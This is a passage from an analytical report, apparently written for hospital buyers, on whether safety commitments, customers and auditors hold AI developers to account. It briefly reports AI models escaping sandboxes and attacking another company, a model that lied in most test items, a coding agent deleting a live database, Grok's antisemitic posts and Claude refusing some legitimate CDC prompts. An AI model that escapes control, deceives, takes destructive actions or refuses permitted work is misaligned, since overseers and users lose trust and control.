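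The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta and Amazon each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%, although it had only had five months. xAI and the Chinese laboratories hadn't signed.

| What the companies agreed to do | What their documents showed |
|---|---|
| Describe what their models can do | All 16 did |
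| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Average score 34%; eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights from theft | Average score 17%; 11 companies scored zero |
| Share non-public safety information with the government | Only OpenAI and Anthropic did |
| Give trust and safety teams real power | Only Google and Inflection did |
| Help citizens understand AI | None did |

The companies did best at describing their models' abilities, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. They had less to gain from showing that they protected their models' weights, and some had a good reason to withhold details of their security, because such details can help a thief.

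Some companies that scored zero may have kept their promises without saying so, because only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no models that generate either and got the points automatically. Meta earned a point for protecting children by working with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

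The commitments were often worded so loosely that it is hard to say what would count as breaking them. For example, companies agreed "generally" to advance privacy. Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell which actions the companies would have taken without signing. The scores are therefore better evidence of how much a company discloses than of whether it keeps its promises when doing so is against its interests.

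### The frameworks promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies made a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out which risks it considered intolerable and what it would do as its models approached them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below the limits it had set.

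Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, including those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had signed in Seoul but weren't on the list. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, so they had no promise to break, but that doesn't count in their favour.

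Stopping work on a profitable model costs a company far more than publishing a framework. All twelve frameworks described safeguards for released models. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. xAI's framework covered halting a release but not development.

xAI met the deadline only with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, and took six more months to publish a fuller version. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the August 2025 version barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. It argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher, who writes for The Midas Project, a group that tracks developers' safety policies, replies that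 losing control of a model is arguably a bigger danger when it acts on its own, as coding models do. xAI's next relevant model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

That episode is damaging because the promise was so clear. A company with a vaguer framework could have released the same model, and no one could have pointed to a number it had ignored. xAI deserves some credit for setting a limit that outsiders could check, and for publishing the score that showed it had broken its promise.

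Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a safety report, although it had agreed at the White House to publish one for every significant new release. A six-page summary followed about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that the first version was "experimental" and that it had tested the model for safety. When 60 British politicians accused the company that August of breaking its Seoul promise, it replied that it was honouring its public commitments. Its defence depends on whether a model counts as released when the public can already use it. Publishing on time would have been a small burden for Google, so the delay is some evidence of its priorities, but outsiders could detect it from the publication dates alone.

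One dispute from February 2026 was harder for outsiders to judge. OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" ability in cybersecurity, which seemed to require safeguards against misalignment under its own framework. Deep in its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet that standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, an ability it admits it has no robust test for. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both examined the text and concluded that it wasn't ambiguous.

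The same month, Google released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and then added that Google had done further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If she is right, Google's first answer was wrong as well as incomplete, but nobody outside Google can confirm this. In both disputes the company interpreted its own rule, and no independent body could overrule it before the launch.

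### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI made a promise that looked unusually precise. It would give 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. By May 2024, both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had broken up the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to its promised share.

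OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do on safety and said it was committed to doing it. In these replies, neither OpenAI nor Altman said how much computing power the team had received.

The promise was less precise than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had in mid-2023, so if the company's capacity grew tenfold, the pledge would amount to only 2% of the new total. OpenAI also didn't specify how much the team would get each year, so it could have given the team almost nothing at first and still claimed that it would catch up by 2027.

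OpenAI did more harm by hiding that it had fallen short of its pledge than by falling short. If Fortune's sources were right, people who admired OpenAI for the pledge relied on it for most of a year while the company wasn't keeping it. They found out because disappointed employees left and talked. OpenAI never announced that it was withdrawing the pledge, so a buyer who missed the news might still believe in it.

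### When a company rewrites its own rule

In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the company's core commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety standards.

Defending the company, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, gave another reason. He wrote that the threat of a ruinous pause had created enormous pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous abilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. If he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can make a developer's own test results less trustworthy, because the people who interpret them know that a bad result could force a damaging pause.

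In 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that developers would discard safety policies once they became inconvenient, because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate rules that threaten their returns. Anthropic's revision fits that prediction, but it also fits a sincere developer that would slow down only if its rivals did. Either kind of developer would have revised the policy in much the same way, so the revision is weak evidence about which kind Anthropic is.

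Anthropic received credit for more than two years for a commitment to pause, then removed the commitment as its models grew more capable. In the language of costly signals, it had tied its hands, but in a way it could reverse, and the consequence of reversing it was a round of bad publicity. A hospital should therefore trust a similar pledge from any developer only as far as the embarrassment of withdrawing it would deter the developer from doing so.

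Still, a hospital that read version 3.0 could stop counting on a pause and either ask for a commitment in its contract or choose another supplier. Customers who relied on OpenAI's computing pledge didn't get that chance. If buyers punish open revisions as severely as hidden ones, they give developers a reason to leave the old text on the website and quietly ignore it.

Just before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary policy, to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The state can therefore enforce only the vaguer document, and Anthropic can change its more detailed promises at will. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because the company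 designed it to be easy to follow.

### Paused training and deleted data

Developers sometimes make sacrifices they never promised. OpenAI halted part of its training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the company paused frontier training and moved resources into safety. The pause was narrower than that headline suggests. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that only some training stopped, and Axios described a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning.

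A month later, OpenAI's agents escaped again. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It says frontier training now runs without live internet access.

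Together the pauses lasted about 25 days, a real setback when rivals release new models every few weeks. But OpenAI had strong reasons to pause even if it cared only about money, because its agents had broken into another company and a state attorney general had sent it a subpoena. A careless developer in that position might well have paused too, if only to avoid a second lawsuit. Outsiders also can't see which training runs stopped or how the chips were used instead, though an AAL-3 auditor could.

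How quickly OpenAI admitted the September escape may be more informative than the pause. OpenAI told the public within about a week, whereas customers had waited about three months to learn of the first warning signs before the Hugging Face attack.

Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, gave up some of a model's ability rather than delay its release. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reports that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

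Because Moonshot published the weights in November, anyone can measure the model's remaining skill. They can't verify the 90.5%, because Moonshot didn't release the version that achieved it, and they can't search the training data for what is missing. Deleting training data makes particular sense for a company that releases its weights, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals in an afternoon but has to work harder to teach it things it never learned. A model that scores 81% can still do plenty of damage, though, and a hospital worried about hackers would be right to be more alarmed by that score than reassured by what Moonshot gave up.

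### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most expensive promise on record concerns what the American military may do with Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began, and the two sides agree on most of it. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to remove every restriction on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, which its terms for the military had always ruled out.

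On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would cut it off from the government and designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. He also raised the possibility of instead using emergency powers to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. President Trump issued his order to federal agencies the next day, and Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

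This makes the refusal better evidence than Anthropic's delay of the first Claude, because Hegseth had told the company what he would do if it refused. After he carried out the threat, Anthropic said that no amount of "intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

The size of Anthropic's loss is less clear. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that the company told the court in March it expected to immediately lose more than $150 million a year from Pentagon contracts. Anthropic also said that a partner had already dropped Claude from a Food and Drug Administration project, which Anthropic had hoped would bring in over $100 million, and that some private customers had paused or cut deals. Its finance chief warned that the total loss for 2026 could reach "multiple billions of dollars".

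Anthropic was suing at the time, so it had a reason to give high estimates of its losses. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) puts its annual sales rate in early March at about $19 billion, more than double the rate at the end of 2025. The Pentagon contracts were less than 1% of that. A loss of $3 billion would have been about 16% of annual sales, but a court suspended the government's measures on 26 March, before their full effect could show. The company took a serious risk, but its losses so far seem modest.

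The government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The two cases went to different courts, which have disagreed about whether the government acted legally.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What it decided |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in California | Suspended the government's measures |
| April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the parallel designation |
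| 27 August | District court in California | Ruled that the measures were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one |

In April the appeals judges called the harm to Anthropic "relatively contained", the Washington Examiner reports in *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

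Neither ruling gives reason to doubt that Anthropic kept its word. The best evidence that it did comes from the government, which had good reason to portray the company badly and complained that it wouldn't give in. Outsiders rarely get such good evidence about a developer's promises, and they got it only because the dispute went to court, where both sides had to hand over their emails.

Anthropic can show that it refused to sign away its two restrictions on the military's use of Claude, but not that nobody has ignored them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the restrictions exist only in writing. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and can't see what the military asks Claude to do.

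The Pentagon's case against Anthropic was also about trust. Officials first suggested that the company might tamper with Claude during a military operation. By August they had conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that they couldn't trust a company that criticised them in the press. The district judge found no articulable basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage anything. But ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the appeals court's majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law wasn't meant for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

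A hospital may have some sympathy for both sides. It would like a supplier with principles, but it also needs a model that won't refuse a legitimate request in an emergency. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had that problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts and Anthropic had to arrange a fix. Customers can accept restrictions stated in the contract more easily than ones they discover in use. Anthropic's restrictions were in its terms from the start, and in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost while the military moved to another company.

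Anthropic refused the Pentagon in the same month that it dropped its promise to pause. The refusal put some of its revenue at risk, while a pause could have made it fall behind its competitors, which its leaders seem to want to avoid more than losing that revenue. A hospital can reasonably conclude that Anthropic will turn down a large customer over a principle it has stated publicly, but it has much less reason to think the company would hold back a model it needed to keep up with OpenAI.

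## How users and customers choose, and whether they reward safety

Reputation can keep developers careful only if buyers pay extra for safety or leave a developer that neglects it, and sceptics expect most buyers to do neither. Two days after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, its Claude app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. But later that year Replit, a coding company that had been a large Anthropic customer, moved most of its AI spending to OpenAI for a discount.

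### What buyers go by

People choosing a chatbot usually try one and keep it if the answers seem good. They may have started with that one because a friend recommended it, they knew the name, or it came with their phone. After a few months they are used to it. They might notice a certificate on the developer's website, but few people look for one.

Psychologists call these pieces of information cues. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which a cue affects trust only if people notice it and can interpret it. A pleasant writing style may therefore increase trust in a developer more than a rigorous test result that users don't read.

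Most of these cues are poor evidence of alignment. Familiarity grows with use even if the model has hidden faults. If ten hospitals praise a model's discharge letters, an eleventh has good evidence about the letters, but none of the ten could see how the model behaves when unwatched. If nine of them bought the model only because the first one had, their recommendation also reflects less independent judgment than it seems to. An outside certificate could in principle give buyers information they cannot get by using the model, if the certifier examined the right thing.

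### What a procurement team asks for

A consumer accepts the developer's standard terms with a click, but a hospital's procurement team sends questionnaires, has lawyers and security staff read the answers, and can refuse to sign. In the United States, the team typically asks for most of the following.

| What the team asks for | What it covers | Bearing on alignment |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm's check of the supplier's security controls, and sometimes of privacy | None |
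| Business associate agreement | Legal duties of a company that handles patient records | None |
| Terms on data use | Whether the developer may store requests or train on them | None |
| Copyright indemnity | Who pays if someone sues over the model's output | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the company has a system for managing AI risks | Indirect, because it concerns procedures and not the model's conduct |
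| System card | The developer's own account of its tests | Direct, but the developer chooses the tests |
| Notice of incidents and model changes | Events after the hospital signs | Direct, if the supplier agrees to it |

The emphasis on data protection is understandable, because regulators fine hospitals that leak records and an accountant can verify whether a company encrypts its disks. Nobody has an equally settled way to check alignment. A supplier could satisfy every request in the first four rows and still sell a badly aligned model.

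A system card is the most relevant document on the list, but it can run to hundreds of pages, and a procurement team may have nobody whose job is to read it. The team's security specialists can judge an answer about encryption but may not know whether a particular score on a deception test should worry them.

An indemnity that covered harm from a model's misconduct could be a useful costly signal, like a product warranty. But standard indemnities mostly cover intellectual property, and suppliers commonly limit their other liability to about a year's fees. Under such a limit, a hospital that pays $100,000 a year and suffers $5 million of harm might recover 2% of its loss.

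### Distrusted companies with a billion users

In a Pew Research Center survey in November 2026, 33% of American adults had confidence in the leaders of technology companies, the lowest figure for any group Pew asked about (Ludwig, 2026, *Key finding*). Three in five Britons were not fans of the big AI companies, according to polls reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026). However, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular.

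These polls don't measure whether people would rely on a particular product. Pew's question was about acting in the public's best interests, and a customer can doubt that a chief executive cares about the public but still expect the company's model to fix a spreadsheet. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question to Americans dated 13 November, is even broader, so people who answer it may be thinking of honesty, competence, politics or jobs.

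A 2025 study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries about AI systems themselves. Only 46% were willing to trust AI, but 66% used it regularly, so at least a fifth were regular users who weren't willing to trust it.

More than a billion people now use AI. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users and 50 million subscribers by the end of February 2026, 9to5Mac reports. People can sensibly use something they distrust if they check its answers or if little depends on them, as when a traveller asks a chatbot for restaurants. But checking explains only some of this use, because the KPMG study also found that two-thirds of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy.

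Many users don't choose their model. A doctor, for example, uses the one her hospital bought, and her opinion of the developer doesn't affect its sales unless she complains to someone who decides what the hospital buys.

Whether buyers reward safety depends more on whom they distrust than on how much. Someone who distrusts every developer equally has no reason to leave one for another, but might use less AI or vote for stricter laws. In the opinion article *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, Johnson (2026) argues that most American voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's interest. That distrust could affect elections without winning the most careful developer any customers.

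### Certificates, proofs and what people would pay

Tausch and colleagues tested whether outside assurance raises trust. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it an adviser should invest. A quarter had an AI adviser with no assurance. Others had an AI that a well-known German inspection body had certified, an AI with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly, or a certified human.

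| Adviser | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, proven correct | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust in the AI. The results also give little support to the paper's subtitle, which suggests that proof may be "decisive for investment behavior". Median investment rose by €15,000, but if assurance made no difference, gaps in average investment at least as large as those in the study would arise by chance more than half the time. People with the proven adviser felt they understood it better, although the proof hardly explained how it worked.

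The researchers then told half the participants that the adviser had made 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. The average person told of gains trusted the adviser more than about 89% of those told of losses did. The participants had read that market conditions were partly responsible, so they were crediting and blaming the adviser for luck. The proof was much stronger evidence of quality than one good result, but only the result changed people's minds.

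The experiment used imaginary money, and its descriptions of the certificate and the proof may have made them less reassuring. The certificate's description included a warning that it did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, and the proof's description included a similar warning about standards and procedures. Few real certificates display such warnings so prominently. Tausch and colleagues also think that professional buyers might respond differently, because they have the time and training to learn how much assurance a proof provides.

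Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to resemble the Swiss population, for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. A label significantly increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it for low-stakes tasks such as planning a route, and even more for high-stakes ones such as medical diagnosis. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy more readily than worries about the model's performance.

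The difference in method may explain part of the disagreement. The Swiss participants rated each use of AI without a label and then with one, so they could see what had changed and perhaps guess what the researchers hoped to find. Each German participant saw only one version. Real buyers are somewhere in between, since they can compare suppliers but rarely see two that differ only in a certificate.

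*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one experiment in which labels raised trust in AI and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, in which they didn't. This may be because a label helps a product that people are unsure about but adds little to one they already trust. The developer's own choice of words may affect trust less. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), calling a car's AI "trustworthy" had no statistically significant effect on whether people thought such technology exploits its advantage over users.

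A developer can't fund testing with higher trust scores on a questionnaire. To estimate what a feature is worth in money, researchers use conjoint experiments, in which people repeatedly choose between products that differ in price and several features. If adding a feature raises a product's appeal by 3 points and each extra euro in price lowers it by 1, the feature is worth €3.

In 2022 Pascal König, Stefan Wurster and Markus Siewert published such an experiment on AI assistants with more than 1,000 people in Germany. The participants valued an assistant that could explain itself, but a small price increase outweighed this benefit. They hardly cared about energy efficiency. That fits the externality argument, because explanations help the buyer, while saving energy mostly helps everyone else. Preventing an AI catastrophe would also mostly help people other than the buyer, although buyers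 may worry more about a catastrophe than about energy use.

### A weekend of deleted apps

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement just after Anthropic lost its contract. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, puts its value at up to $200 million. The number of Americans deleting ChatGPT from their phones nearly quadrupled on Saturday 28 February from the day before, according to estimates from the app-research firm Sensor Tower cited by Lee (2026) in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% the same day, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

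| Change from the previous day, United States | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, Sunday 1 March | −5% | +8% |

On 2 March, Americans downloaded Claude more often than ChatGPT for the first time.

These percentages make the boycott look bigger than it was. Claude's daily American users rose by about 27% between Thursday and Sunday, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large. If that ratio held in the United States, Claude's gain equalled less than half of 1% of ChatGPT's users. ChatGPT's fall may also partly reflect the weekend, because Lee puts its daily users only 2% below the previous week's level.

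Still, a small boycott can be expensive if the people who leave are paying customers. About 830,000 subscribers paying $20 a month bring in $200 million a year, and they would make up less than 2% of ChatGPT's 50 million subscribers. Nobody has shown that this many left, or that those who did stayed away for a year. Lee's figures end on 3 March, and Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear.

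Claude was already attracting attention before the dispute. It was the 124th most popular app in Apple's American store on 28 January, and 9to5Mac reports that it reached the top ten on 13 February, after the Super Bowl advertisement about ChatGPT's ads. But judging by Lee's figures, it had dropped out of the top 20 by 22 February, so the advertisement alone can't explain its return. Anthropic had also recently made switching easier by simplifying the transfer of another chatbot's memories to Claude.

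Political motives are harder to separate from ethical ones. President Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and some people probably installed Claude to annoy him. Others objected to surveillance or autonomous weapons. Either way, they were responding to how a customer could use the models. A boycott of this kind gives developers a reason to refuse unpopular contracts, but not to spend another month on alignment tests that few of these users would hear about.

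### Why large customers moved to OpenAI

Business customers spend far more than most consumers, and the best-documented switches in 2026 were about cost. In May, Anthropic's models did 57% of the AI coding work at Rippling, an HR software company, and OpenAI's did 16%, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*. By October, OpenAI's share was 52% and Anthropic's was 18%, according to a summary of the report in Parekh (2026), *AI: Anthropic’s Margin, OpenAI’s Opportunity*. Rippling's chief executive said that the company wanted to cut costs and that OpenAI was cheaper.

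Replit had planned to stay with Anthropic, but Anthropic wouldn't renew an earlier discount unless Replit promised to spend more. OpenAI offered more than 30% off a contract worth over $100 million a year, and Replit moved most of its spending there. *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'* (Forlini, 2026) had already reported in August that an 80% cut in the price of one OpenAI model helped to win Replit over. *Replit* (outages.live, 2026) lists a fault affecting Anthropic's models on Replit on 2 December, so Replit hadn't dropped Anthropic altogether.

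Replit had good reason to care about how models behave, because in July 2025 its coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. But the published accounts of its switch from Anthropic to OpenAI concern price and discounts, and don't mention safety. If Replit thought Anthropic's models were safer, it apparently valued the extra safety at less than the tens of millions of dollars a year it saved by leaving.

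Replit may have seen no difference in safety between Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI Safety Index graded the two companies C+ and C, and a buyer who considers two suppliers equally careful should choose the cheaper one. OpenAI's models also had to be good enough for the work, and some customers wanted better service. One start-up told The Information that OpenAI's engineers joined its internal chat to fix problems, and Anthropic's did not. Replit is also unusually sensitive to price because it resells AI to programmers and keeps the difference between what they pay and what the models cost.

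Smaller buyers have responded to discounts too. Parekh describes an American bank with more than $7 billion in assets that had begun moving some work to Claude. OpenAI let the bank double its ChatGPT accounts to 500 for the same price of about $40,000 a year, or less than $7 per account per month. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in August that customers were using cheaper alternatives to Anthropic's most powerful model. Some of these may have been Anthropic's own smaller models.

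Replit's move took a few hours of programming, and a few days for its products. A customer that can leave so quickly can punish a careless developer, but it can also leave a careful one over price.

Discounts also shrink the profit that Klein and Leffler thought kept sellers honest. Anthropic has told partners that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of running its models, is about 75%. On $100 million of sales it would keep $75 million, but matching a 30% discount would cut that to $45 million, or 40% less. OpenAI has projected computing costs well above its revenue this year, so its investors are in effect paying for part of the discount. A careful developer may struggle to charge extra for safety when a rival can afford to sell at a loss, even if customers would have paid a little more.

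### Lawsuits and scandals

Harm to users has not visibly driven most of them away. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users that month and 900 million six months later. Its growth did slow, with monthly users rising by 5% between August and November, compared with 30% for Google's Gemini, according to Sensor Tower figures in 9to5Mac.

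The lawsuit is only one possible reason for the slowdown. Google released a very popular image generator on the same day the Raines filed their suit, and ChatGPT had already reached many of the people most likely to want it. Researchers can't tell from total user numbers how many more people would have joined without the lawsuit. They would need to compare similar groups of people who had and had not heard about it.

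On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot, Grok, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Six days later, the Pentagon announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Pentagon must have begun the process well before the posts appeared, and it may have expected the version it was buying to behave differently, but it evidently didn't consider the scandal a reason to delay. Consumers' reaction is harder to measure, because many people use Grok inside X and might keep doing so for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

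### Recruits and regulators

A developer that gains few customers by being careful may still find it easier to hire. Recruits often know more than customers do, because they can ask friends inside the company how it makes decisions, and once they join they can see for themselves. If 200 researchers each wanted an extra $50,000 a year to work for a developer they considered careless, the developer would have to pay $10 million more a year. In the earlier example, where skipping tests saves $10 million, that would be enough to keep the developer careful even if staff had only a 10% chance of finding out that it had skipped them. Customers with a 2% chance of finding out would have to be able to take away $50 million in yearly profit to have the same effect.

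There is some evidence that job seekers prefer socially useful work. In 2019 the economists Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List reported an experiment in which they set up a real firm and varied its job advertisements. Among more than 1,100 job seekers, describing the firm's work as socially useful attracted 25% more applicants, about as many as a 36% pay rise would have. These job seekers were not AI researchers, though, and they were responding to the firm's description of itself, which a careless firm could copy.

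The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. Jan Leike, one of the best-known people to make that move, had criticized OpenAI's approach to safety. But engineers may also have moved because Anthropic was growing fast, its shares were rising in value, and many programmers liked Claude. When Meta tried to hire researchers from its rivals that summer with enormous pay offers, Amodei said that Anthropic lost far fewer people than other companies did. He credited their belief in the company's mission, but as Anthropic's chief executive he had an interest in saying so. All of this happened before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

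Safety-minded recruits can improve a developer's conduct from inside, or leave and describe what they saw, as some of OpenAI's did over its computing pledge. They can also lend a company credibility it hasn't earned. If a hospital hears that its supplier employs many safety researchers, it should ask whether those researchers can stop a launch.

Regulators can reward developers too, by spending less time investigating them or trusting their paperwork. The European Commission offers less administrative work and more legal certainty to companies that sign its code of practice than to those that show compliance in other ways. Regulators can also act much faster than customers. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children.

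Governments don't always favour the developer with the stricter rules. The American government labelled Anthropic a security risk over the same refusal that won it new consumers.

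## Can auditors see enough, and do they report honestly?

Most customers don't investigate a developer's safety work themselves, so they rely heavily on auditors. An auditor can fail them by missing a problem, or by finding it and not reporting it. Older industries provide much better evidence on the second failure, because researchers there could measure actual conditions and compare them with what auditors reported.

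### Auditors who want to be hired again

In most industries, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Suppose an auditor finds that an AI developer skipped tests before a launch. The auditor expects $5 million in future profit from this client, and an honest report gives it a 50% chance of losing the work, an average loss of $2.5 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 2% chance that it will be exposed and lose $20 million in business from other clients. That is an average loss of only $400,000, so an auditor that cares only about money will keep quiet.

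In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether different incentives would make auditors more honest. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Highly polluting plants there had been required since 1996 to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year to measure the pollution in the plants' waste water and smoke.

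Plants could reportedly buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, which was less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them all. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review. This happened under rules that looked strict. A plant that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity, auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their licences, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

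The experiment covered 473 plants for two years. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid, and how much | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the auditor's readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20% without warning |
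| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

The new fee was high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. The repeat measurements, called back-checks, typically took place about ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges that did them weren't allowed to audit these plants, so they weren't competing with the auditors for business.

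Near the end of the second year, the team also arranged back-checks at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than readings far below it. Under the new system, such false reports were 80% less common, or about 6% of readings.

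Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The researchers compared each of these firms' work under the two systems and found the same improvement, so the new system hadn't simply attracted more honest firms.

The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the plants' readings varied), and the dirtiest plants cut their emissions most. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so accurate reports put those plants at the greatest risk. An honest audit might change an AI developer's behavior much less if nobody with similar powers acted on it.

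### Why the parts of the reform need each other

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that the accuracy bonus improved reporting further in the second year. The AI auditor's figures make it easier to see why they argue for keeping the parts together.

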